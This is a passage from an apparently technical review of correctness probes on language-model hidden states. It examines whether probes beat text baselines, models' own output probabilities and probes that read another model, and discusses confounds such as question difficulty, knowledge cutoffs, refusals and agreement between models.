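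Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts by dropping question types that are easier to guess or by testing both classifiers on domains absent from training. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, and each margin is the probe's score minus the encoder's. HotpotQA questions require two linked facts, and Explain questions require a description of a named subject.

| Dataset | Encoder | Probe | Margin |
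|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, fewer question types | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
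| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Two of these margins differ from the ones the paper reports. It gives 0.085 for the original Mintaka, which does not match its own AUROCs. It gives 0.122 for the original HotpotQA, using an encoder score of 0.684 that it reports elsewhere for a different dataset.

The fall in the probe's own score is the clearest result. On ParaRel it dropped by 0.185 when the domains changed, so much of the original 0.888 depended on testing in familiar domains. Seo and colleagues also conclude from growing margins that removing shortcuts makes the probe use more model-side information. The margins do grow on ParaRel and HotpotQA, but on Mintaka the margin hardly changes once the arithmetic is corrected, and on Explain it falls by more than half.

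In one comparison, they told an instruction-tuned Llama to answer in one word and used the average probability of its most likely first tokens as a confidence score. On ParaRel, this score had an AUROC of 0.692 on the original domains and 0.731 on the new ones, where the probe had 0.703. It also beat the probe on the most restricted version of Mintaka, by 0.755 to 0.728, but not on Explain. On short factual questions from new domains, Llama's output probabilities therefore ranked right and wrong answers at least as well as the probe did, which weakens the case that only the hidden states retain a useful signal.

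### Why AUROCs cannot simply be subtracted

AQE assumes that the performance of the two kinds of information adds up:

$$A(Q, M) \approx A(Q) + A(M)$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, $Q$ is question-side information and $M$ is model-side information. The equation cannot be literally true, because if both sources are pure noise, each has an AUROC of 0.5 and so do the two together, but the sum is 1. The difference can still measure improvement, but its size depends on the baseline's AUROC.

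The bell-curve formula for AUROC given earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose that the two sources produce scores of that kind and are independent among right answers and among wrong answers. The best combination then satisfies

$$z_{QM}^2 = z_Q^2 + z_M^2, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Take a model-side signal that would reach an AUROC of 0.70 on its own. Added to a question-side signal of 0.826, as on the original ParaRel, it raises the total by 0.033. Added to one of 0.576, as on the new domains, it raises the total by 0.136. The margin quadruples although the model-side signal has stayed the same.

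The formula reverses the conclusion when applied to the ParaRel scores. The original scores of 0.826 and 0.888 imply that the model-side signal alone has an AUROC of 0.78, while the new-domain scores of 0.576 and 0.703 imply 0.69. The margin doubled, but the implied model-side signal became weaker. The values 0.78 and 0.69 are not measurements, because real scores may not follow bell curves and the two sources are unlikely to be independent. Still, the doubled margin does not prove that the probe used more model-side information.

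Question-side and model-side information are unlikely to be independent, because models tend to know more about famous subjects and fame is partly visible in the question. If a model knows a fact because its subject is famous, an encoder that recognises the subject can also predict that the model will answer correctly. Subtraction assigns all of this shared information to the question. Seo and colleagues describe their method as a case of Shapley analysis, a way of dividing credit among factors. A full Shapley value would average the improvement from adding model-side information first with the improvement from adding it last. AQE uses only the improvement from adding it last, because nobody can observe model-side information alone.

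The encoder can also make the margin overstate model-side information. It scored 0.576 on the new ParaRel domains, close to chance, but a larger network might have recognised which questions were hard. The margin of 0.128 would then include question-side information that the encoder missed. Because the two errors have opposite signs, the margin is neither an upper nor a lower bound on model-side information.

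### Adding hidden states to a combined baseline

A better design gives one predictor everything except the hidden states, then adds them and measures the improvement. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their baseline combines the prompt with the answer's identity, form and text, its token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers, so it controls for much more than the question. The hidden states come from the answer, so this is an answer-side probe.

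The models answered multiple-choice cybersecurity questions and questions whose answer was the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness. A response to the second kind counted as an error if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The table shows AUROC for detecting errors.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
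| Identifiers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

When used alone, the probe did best on the identifiers, but it added almost nothing there. This is largely because each identifier is always real or always invented, and the main split allowed training and test questions to share identifiers. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier strings reached 0.983.

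The multiple-choice gains are better evidence that hidden states add information, but they depend on how complete the baseline is. Llama usually wrote an explanation with its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and repeated answers increased the gain in both models but lowered the final score. For Qwen, replacing the linear classifier that read the hidden states with a small neural network reduced the gain to 0.0045, with a confidence interval that included zero.

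These gains are directly relevant to retained calibration because the baseline already includes a post-trained model's outputs. On multiple choice, the hidden states contained some information about errors that the baseline lacked, but the improvement was modest. The study measured ranking and did not test whether the extra information would give calibrated probabilities.

### The knowledge cutoff and ConfabQA

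Questions about recent events give probes another shortcut. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a test mixes easy questions about events before the cutoff with questions about events after it, most of the model's right answers will be to the earlier questions and most of its wrong answers to the later ones. A probe can then predict correctness by recognising a recent year in the question.

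Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a question set called ConfabQA to break the link between a question's date and whether the model answers it correctly. Of its 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, 143 concern well-known facts from before the training cutoff, 153 concern obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 concern later events. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model studied, answered 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of these groups correctly. The obscure questions matter most because the model usually got them wrong even though the answers were probably in its training data, so their date alone does not predict the outcome.

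Kazei compared a question-only probe with four baselines. One uses the frequencies of words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. Another uses simple features such as length, capital letters and any year mentioned. A third adds the question's domain to those features, and a fourth also adds a label of well-known, obscure or post-cutoff. The person who built the question set assigned that label, so the fourth baseline uses slightly more than the question text. The probe is a logistic regression on hidden states compressed to 16 numbers each. For each group, the table shows the percentage of questions classified correctly by the probe at its best layer and by the best baseline.

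| Questions for Qwen3-1.7B | Always guess the commoner class | Best baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Obscure only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |

Before the cutoff, the probe beats constant guessing by 32 points but the best baseline by only 3. Reporting only the first comparison would make the probe seem to show strong self-knowledge. The margins over the best baseline are no larger than the typical variation between test folds, which was 3 to 6 points. Choosing the best of 29 layers also helps the probe slightly, since a simplified version of the procedure still gave an average margin of 0.6 points with randomly shuffled labels.

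The same hidden states predicted refusals better than correctness. Among questions that Qwen did not answer correctly, a probe separated refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, 7.4 points above the best baseline. Kazei's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must encode the refusal by the time it writes the first word. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the hidden states need not encode it.

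### Larger margins on Llama 3.2 3B

On PopQA, a set of questions generated from a database of facts, and TriviaQA, correctness probes beat the best text baseline by much more on Llama 3.2 3B than on Qwen3-1.7B. On class-balanced samples, where half the answers are right, the margins were 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA for Llama, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. This contrast did not appear on ConfabQA, where Llama's balanced margin over all questions was only 0.9 points. Its margins within the pre-cutoff and obscure groups were 11 to 12 points, but both were consistent with zero in a resampling test that accounted for the small number of questions.

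Refusals account for part of the PopQA and TriviaQA margins. Llama declined 62.9% of PopQA questions, and the probe's labels treated a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, so a probe that detected only upcoming refusals would have done well. Kazei therefore repeated the test on attempted answers alone, with these accuracies:

| Dataset | Model | Best text baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
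| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 79.2 | +3.3 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6 | 82.4 | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 69.4 | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5 | 74.2 | +17.7 |

About 83% of Llama's margin remains, which is good evidence that its probe uses more than refusal and surface features of the text. It is weaker evidence that Llama's hidden states contain much more information about correctness. On PopQA, the two probes differ by only 3.2 points. The other 14.3 points of the difference in margins come from the text baseline's lower score on Llama, although Kazei says a lower baseline does not explain the gap.

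The baseline may be weak partly because this test had only 102 right and 102 wrong answers from Llama on PopQA, compared with 355 of each from Qwen3-1.7B, so the text classifier had less to learn from. Sample size can't be the whole reason, because Qwen3-4B had about as few examples as Llama in the main PopQA test and its margin was only 5.8 points.

PopQA also particularly favors probes that read hidden states. Its questions follow templates and differ mainly in the name they contain. A classifier trained on word counts can learn almost nothing from a name that appears once, while a language model's hidden state may reflect how familiar the name is. Familiarity predicts whether the model answers correctly, but a well-read person could often judge how familiar a name is, so familiarity is partly question-side information by the definition used here. Kazei acknowledges that the text baselines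 probably understate what a general text classifier could do.

Kazei suggests that Llama's margin comes from its post-training. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently but wrongly, and the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma 2 mention no such stage. If so, post-training may have created or strengthened the signal, and it would be wrong to call it retained calibration. The models differ in many other ways, and the study includes no base version of Llama, so the cause remains uncertain.

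To see whether the probes relied on features of one dataset, Kazei trained them on each of the three datasets and tested them unchanged on the other two. The table shows how far their average accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the test set's majority class, in percentage points.

| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% |
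| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% |

Llama's 81% is the share of its advantage over constant guessing that remained, and constant guessing is much easier to beat than the text baselines. Kazei fitted a word-frequency classifier as a control for the transfer test but reports no scores for it. The negative values for the other two models may partly reflect a badly placed cutoff, which can push accuracy below constant guessing even when a probe still ranks the answers well.

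Refusals complicate Llama's result again, because the transfer test counted them as incorrect. Llama probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA reached about 94% on ConfabQA. But Llama answered 239 of the 296 pre-cutoff questions correctly and only one of the 488 later ones, so a rule that predicts success before the cutoff and failure after it would score 92.6%. Llama also refused nearly all the later questions, so a probe that detects only refusals would transfer well to this set. A transfer test restricted to attempted answers would better estimate how well the correctness signal transfers.

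### Difficulty for people, for models and for one model

General difficulty is the hardest shortcut to remove. Seo and colleagues expected it to matter little because questions within one dataset tend to be similarly hard. That may be true of simple factual sets, but many mathematics and coding benchmarks are designed to span a wide range of difficulty. On those, "difficulty" can mean three things: how often people fail a question (human difficulty), how often language models in general fail it (population difficulty), or the share of a model's own repeated attempts that are correct (its success rate). A correctness probe tries to predict the model's own success rate.

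Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured population difficulty as the fraction of a reference group $M$ of language models that fail problem $p$:

$$\hat D_M(p) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \mathbf{1}[\text{model } m \text{ fails } p]$$

With eight models, this correlated with human difficulty at 0.535 on E2H-AMC, a set of American school competition problems, and at 0.354 on HARP, another mathematics set. Problems that are hard for people are therefore often hard for models, but not reliably so.

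Bao and colleagues tested whether signs of uncertainty in one model's outputs track difficulty for the other models. On problems the model had solved, semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, correlated with population difficulty at 0.476 on E2H-AMC and 0.398 on HARP. How often the model changed its answer when the problem was reworded correlated at 0.550 and 0.423. So measures of one model's behaviour partly reflect difficulty for models in general. The study did not examine hidden states, but a probe could learn from the same correlation.

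A problem's difficulty for humans is easy to read from a model's hidden states. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) trained linear probes on 60 models. On the competition problems, the probes' predictions of human difficulty had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true values, and the probes worked better in larger models. They were much worse at predicting difficulty estimated from language models' performance, and improved little with model size on that task. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on olympiad problems with difficulty labels. The probe also rated primary-school arithmetic as easier than the olympiad problems, though the two sets also differ in style.

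In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), question-only probes also predicted human difficulty (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (correlations of 0.40 to 0.64). Both kinds of probe beat word-frequency and length baselines. The paper still concludes that models encode a model-specific notion of difficulty, distinct from the human one.

The lower correlations do not refute this, because a success rate measured from a few attempts is noisy, which limits how well any predictor can correlate with it. If half the variance in the measured rates were sampling noise, even a perfect predictor of the true rate would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Human difficulty estimates based on many people's answers would be less affected by this noise.

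A different weakness of the conclusion is that a signal can differ from human difficulty without being specific to one model. It could reflect how difficult problems are for models in general. Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.8 with how easy a problem is for models in general, and this general ease correlates at 0.8 with one model's success. Even if the probe carried no further information about that model, its predictions would correlate with the model's success at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, the top of the reported range.

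The same doubt applies to the effect of longer reasoning. When the researchers let GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, reason for longer, the probe's predictions moved further from human difficulty. But longer reasoning changed which problems the model solved, and therefore the training labels. A text classifier trained on the new labels might have moved in the same way. The probe also became less accurate as reasoning increased, which is understandable because more of the outcome then depends on text that the model has not yet written when the probe reads its hidden state.

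The strongest evidence for a signal that differs between models comes from routing, which means choosing a model for each question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that using probes to route problems among several models outperformed the best single model, at up to 70% lower cost on a mathematics set. A single ranking of problems from easy to hard cannot achieve this alone, because the router must identify problems that the best model fails and another solves. But it might be enough to know that one model is better at geometry and another at algebra, and a router could tell which subject a problem concerns from the question text.

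Difficulty also matters when researchers compare probes before and after post-training. Lugoloobi and Russell followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through reinforcement learning and found that as test accuracy rose, human difficulty became easier to decode, while difficulty estimated from model performance became harder to decode. A correctness probe refitted after such training could therefore keep or even improve its AUROC by relying more on human difficulty. The probe would be evidence of retained calibration only if it separated the model's successes from its failures on problems that are equally hard for other models.

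## Probes that read a different model

A small sentence encoder may miss kinds of difficulty that a language model would capture, so some researchers use a second language model as the baseline. They grade the answers of a target model, A, and train a self-probe to predict the grades from A's hidden states. They then train an external probe to predict the same grades from the hidden states of another model, B, as it processes the same questions. B has no access to A's activations, so if the external probe does as well as the self-probe, the self-probe's success is not evidence that A has self-knowledge.

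*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same standard to models' reports about themselves. It holds that a model with privileged access to its own state should beat another model given the same external information. Results on such reports are mixed, and the two described here do not concern correctness probes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of itself predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

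A tie between the two probes doesn't prove that A lacks self-knowledge. Models tend to know the same things, so B's familiarity with a fact also predicts whether A knows it. B may also be the better reader of questions in general, which would hide a real advantage of A's own hidden states. Running the comparison in both directions helps with this last problem:

$$S = (\text{AUROC}_{A\to A} - \text{AUROC}_{B\to A}) + (\text{AUROC}_{B\to B} - \text{AUROC}_{A\to B})$$

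Here $B\to A$ means predicting A's correctness from B's hidden states. If B's hidden states predict every target's correctness better by the same amount, that amount lowers the first bracket and raises the second, so it cancels. Half of $S$ is the average advantage of self-prediction.

### Two models with different pretraining data

Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A's pretraining data included a high-quality dataset four times, and model B's included it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They fine-tuned each model to output P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer.

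Model A alone answered 650 TriviaQA test questions correctly, and model B alone answered another 826. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right. A averaged 0.463 on those and 0.408 on B's, while B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. Some of the signal therefore differs between models, but each had trained on grades of its own answers, so the difference could still come from information in the question, such as its topic.

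They trained both models on the same grades to remove this difference. A's correctness was equally predictable from either starting model (AUROC 0.863). B's correctness was more predictable from B (0.872) than from A (0.846). This gives $S = 0.026$, an average self-advantage of 0.013 per model. They called the result mixed but encouraging.

### Fine-tuned predictors on MMLU

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more models, and fine-tuned language models as predictors instead of fitting probes to fixed hidden states. They trained each predictor on close to 10,000 graded answers to output the probability that the target model was right. Fine-tuning can create features that the original hidden states lacked, so a tie between two predictors shows that both models can learn the task equally well, but not that their original hidden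 states held the same information.

The table gives their results for two large models on MMLU, with accuracy first and AUROC second. In the setting without answers, the predictor receives only the question.

| Target | Predictor | Without answers | With answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% / 0.747 | 80.7% / 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% / 0.753 | 84.4% / 0.875 |
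| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% / 0.763 | 84.6% / 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% / 0.732 | 84.4% / 0.784 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness because the two predictors' accuracies are so close, at 77.6% and 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well as either predictor. The same is true of Qwen, which answers 83.5% correctly. The accuracies without answers therefore don't establish whether one predictor is better than the other.

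The AUROCs are more useful. Llama and Qwen rank Llama's successes about equally well, but Qwen's AUROC for ranking its own successes is 0.031 higher than Llama's. This gives $S = 0.025$, almost the same as in the Anthropic experiment. Pairing Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3.1-8B gives 0.018, and pairing it with Qwen3-8B gives 0.010. All three values are positive, but noise might produce values this large. Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself without answers, 0.719 and 0.730, so repeating the same comparison can move a score by 0.011. The data are consistent with a small self-advantage or none, and they make a large one unlikely.

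A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of eight models predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained on Qwen3-8B's answers alone. This shows how much a predictor can learn from other models' answers, but it is not a fair test of self-knowledge because the shared predictor had far more training data. The shared predictor also outperformed a specialised predictor on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, although its probabilities needed recalibration on a new dataset. Another version received only the question and the chosen letter. Removing the target model's name from its prompt lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so its ranking ability depended little on which model had answered.

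### Why seeing the answer favours the stronger model

A predictor that sees the answer can work out the question itself and compare results, so the model with more knowledge of the subject has an advantage, regardless of which model wrote the answer. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why Qwen predicts Llama's correctness far better than Llama does in the right-hand column. The effect is even clearer within the Gemma 3 family. With answers visible, the 4-billion-parameter model predicted its own correctness with 68.7% accuracy, while the 27-billion-parameter model predicted the smaller model's correctness with 83.1% accuracy.

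A model that checks its own answer may also repeat the mistake that produced it, and other models share some of these mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give one third. The rate was higher for more accurate models. An outside checker therefore misses many errors, but likely fewer than the model that made them. For both reasons, the setting with answers compares skill at checking and is a poor test of self-knowledge.

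In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave an "observer" model a source text, a question and a finished response written by another model. A linear probe on the observer's hidden states predicted whether the response contained claims that the source did not support. Probes on four observers reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on responses from six other models. Asking each observer directly whether the response contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728.

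This gap matters for the argument for retained calibration because the probe far outperformed the observer model's own statements on a task that involves no self-knowledge. Part of the probe's lead probably comes from training on 15,090 labelled responses, whereas the observer answered without such training.

### Models succeed and fail on the same questions

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that self-probes can match external probes even when a model has real self-knowledge. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and each model served as both target and source. They tested factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and mathematics questions from MATH and GSM1K. They fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, and averaged the AUROCs over layers.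 They call the self-probe's lead over the best external probe the premium gap.

On the full test sets, external probes matched self-probes for all three models in mathematics, and for Llama and Qwen on factual questions. Gemma's self-probe had a small lead on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also the best external source in seven of nine factual comparisons, so its lead may only mean that they encode questions well.

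Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Ashuach and colleagues call this the agreement confound. If Gemma's hidden states encode whether Gemma has retrieved a fact, that model-side information also predicts whether Llama will be right, because the two models are usually right on the same questions. The external probe can then match Llama's self-probe even if Llama's hidden states contain private information.

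*LLM Router* (2026) uses this overlap to predict, from the hidden states of a separate "encoder" model, whether several target models will answer correctly. The method can therefore estimate the success of closed models, whose hidden states are unavailable.

### Testing only where the models disagree

To remove the confound, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all kinds of question but scored them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. A simple model shows why this could work. Let $d$ be the difficulty of a question, $a$ and $b$ the abilities of the two models, and suppose that

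$$p_A = \sigma(a-d), \qquad p_B = \sigma(b-d)$$

are their chances of success. If the outcomes are independent once difficulty is fixed, then

$$\frac{P(\text{only A is right})}{P(\text{only B is right})} = \frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)} = e^{a-b}$$

When the models disagree, the odds that A is the one that is right do not depend on the difficulty $d$, so a probe that reads only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions. The odds can still differ between topics, since A may be better at history and B at science. Both probes can learn these differences from A's grades if both models represent the topics.

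On these questions, self-probes beat external probes for every factual dataset and pair of models. Ashuach and colleagues report an advantage of about 5%. This appears to be the share of the gap between the external probe and a perfect score that the self-probe closes, because the differences in AUROC are smaller. When they added the larger Qwen3-32B as another external source, the layer-averaged differences for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. At each probe's best layer, the differences ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. Self-probes had no consistent advantage in mathematics.

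They report each gap both as a difference in AUROC and as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so the external probe's own AUROC follows:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{external}} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{share}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, this is $1 - 0.034/0.068 = 0.50$. The table gives the implied layer-averaged values, with the external probe first and the self-probe second. The values are approximate because of rounding, and those for MATH could be off by several hundredths.

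| Target | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.39 / 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.55 |

Gemma's self-probe on TriviaQA falls from about 0.75 on the full set to about 0.53 on the disagreements, where Llama's is close to chance. Most of what these probes detect on an ordinary test set therefore predicts success for other models too. The model-specific signal is small, and the study measured only ranking, so it doesn't show whether that signal could yield calibrated probabilities.

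### How the selection penalises external probes

When only one of two models, A and B, answers a question correctly, their correctness labels are opposite. Any score that predicts A's success with an AUROC of $x$ on these questions predicts B's with $1-x$. An external probe that has learned to use signs of B's success therefore predicts A's success incorrectly whenever those signs are accurate.

In an extreme case, both models answer half the questions correctly and agree on 80% of them. A's hidden states contain no information about A's correctness, while B's reveal perfectly whether B will be right and contain nothing else. A's self-probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on both the full set and the disagreements. The external probe learns that A usually succeeds when B does, and reaches 0.8 on the full set. On the disagreements, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so the external probe's AUROC is 0.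 The premium gap for A is therefore 0.5, even though A's hidden states contain no self-knowledge.

Retraining the probes on the disagreements would create the opposite problem. The external probe would learn that A is right whenever B's hidden states indicate failure, and its AUROC in this example would rise to 1. Ashuach and colleagues therefore did not retrain the probes, but without retraining, the reversed labels count against the external probe.

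Their results show signs of this. At the best layer, the figures for Gemma on TriviaQA imply an AUROC of 0.48 for the external probe and 0.56 for the self-probe, so more than a quarter of the gap lies below chance. The distortion could be larger, because an external probe that had learned only which topics Gemma is good at should score above 0.5. Similar effects occur when researchers select test questions by a model's errors. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that removing the questions that were easy for one model left a test that was disproportionately hard for models built on the same pretrained model.

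Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that questions on which the models disagree are harder and the added difficulty changes the hidden states in ways that favour self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should weaken both kinds of probe equally, but external probes weaken more. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about a general shift in difficulty, but not to the one about reversed labels, which also predicts that external probes will weaken more.

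A positive factual gap still suggests that at least one model in the pair has model-side information, although that model may not be the target. The selection can mislead an external probe in this way only if B's hidden states contain information specific to B's success. Self-probes outperformed external probes in all three pairs, so at least two of the three models would need to have such information.

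On questions where A and B disagree, a third model C must agree with exactly one of them, so its signs of success are not automatically the reverse of A's. If A's self-probe beat a probe on C's hidden states on these questions, that would be better evidence about A than beating a probe on B's. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors and gives no answers, could serve the same purpose. Ashuach and colleagues used one on the full test sets, where self-probes had a small advantage over it on factual questions.

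In the factual datasets, the gap was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15. The paper interprets this as a sign of fact retrieval, which would build up as the model processes the question. But retrieval would also build up in the external model and increasingly mislead the external probe, so the depth at which the gap appears doesn't settle what causes it.

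They also tested how much of the self-probes' ordinary performance depends on the things a question mentions. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, placed these in a sentence of the form "This text discusses …", and trained new probes on the hidden states for that sentence. The new probes reached 54% of the original probes' above-chance AUROC on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Much of the signal therefore comes from which people, places and things appear in a question, and another model may be familiar with many of the same ones.

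### What the null result in mathematics adds

MATH shows no premium gap, and its 2,519 to 2,967 disagreements per pair of models make it a good test. If selecting disagreements were enough to create a gap, MATH should show one too, so the absence of one is evidence that the factual gap is not purely an artefact of selection. Under the reversed-label account, this absence also suggests that neither the target's nor the source's hidden states contained much model-specific information about success on these problems.

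The MATH results also show that difficulty still has some effect there. Llama's own probe has an implied AUROC of about 0.38, which is below chance, and this cannot be the result of reading a different model. One possible reason is that the problems only Llama solves tend to be hard, while those only Llama misses tend to be easy. A probe that has learned to score easy problems higher would then rank these questions in the wrong order. When one model is much stronger than another, a single difficulty value is unlikely to affect both in the same way, as the method assumes.

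The evidence from GSM1K is weaker. The dataset has only about 1,000 questions, and each pair of models disagreed on 142 to 216 of them. At the best layer, external probes beat the self-probes of the three original models by 0.090 to 0.145. Comparing a single self-probe with the best of several external probes favours the external probes by chance, especially in samples this small.

The null result also applies only to hidden states at the end of the question. The models could write up to 32 tokens for a factual question and up to 2,048 for a mathematics problem, including their working. That working is available to an answer-side probe but not to a question-only probe, whichever model it reads. However, an outside model can also read the working and check it.

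## Comparisons that hold the question fixed

Comparing right and wrong sampled answers to the same question also removes topic and difficulty as confounds. A probe that detects only the question's topic, format or difficulty would do no better than chance at ranking the right answer above the wrong one.

Question-only probes give every answer to a question the same score, so their AUROC within a question is always 0.5 and the comparison can test only answer-side probes. The comparison also introduces new confounds, because the answers differ in text as well as correctness.

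### Within-question AUROC

Suppose that question $q$ has $n_q^+$ right answers and $n_q^-$ wrong ones, and that a probe gives answer $a$ the score $s(q,a)$. The AUROC for this question alone is

$$A_q = \frac{1}{n_q^+ n_q^-}\sum_{a\ \text{right}}\;\sum_{a'\ \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s(q,a) > s(q,a')] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s(q,a) = s(q,a')] \right)$$

The within-question AUROC averages $A_q$ over the questions that have at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Some studies pool the same-question pairs instead, which gives more weight to questions with many pairs. Ordinary AUROC also includes pairs from different questions, and in a large set these are nearly all the pairs.

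The two measures can rank probes in opposite orders. In the table, two hypothetical probes each score three answers to an easy question, two of them right, and three answers to a hard question, one of them right.

| | Easy (right, right, wrong) | Hard (right, wrong, wrong) | Ordinary AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe X | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
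| Probe Y | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.56 | 1 |

Probe X detects only difficulty, but it has the higher ordinary AUROC. Probe Y ranks every right answer above the wrong answers to the same question, but it also scores the hard question's answers above the easy one's. When the questions are pooled, the hard question's wrong answers therefore rank above the easy question's right answers, which lowers Probe Y's AUROC.

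### Ranking a thousand sampled answers

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) applied this design to factual knowledge. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered roughly 1,700 questions with no documents to consult. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and a language model graded the answers. The researchers added the reference answer to the candidate answers if the model had not produced it.

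They then measured the share of pairs that each of four scores ranked correctly. This is $A_q$ except that ties count as zero. Two scores use the probability that the model assigns to the answer's tokens, one with an adjustment for length and one without. For the third, they asked the model whether the candidate was correct and took the probability of the word "True". The fourth is a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and the candidate. Its training set had 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, so no feature of the question alone could predict the label even during training.

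In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any output score. Its average lead over the best output score was 40%, with leads of 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, the lead was 12.5%.

These gaps are relative, so a 40% lead over an output score that ranks half the pairs correctly would mean the probe ranks 70% correctly. Since no score can exceed 100%, a 57% lead implies that Gemma's best output score ranked at most about 64% of pairs correctly, which is not far above chance. Llama's gap is small mainly because asking Llama to judge a candidate worked well. The amount of knowledge that appears hidden therefore depends on how researchers question the model.

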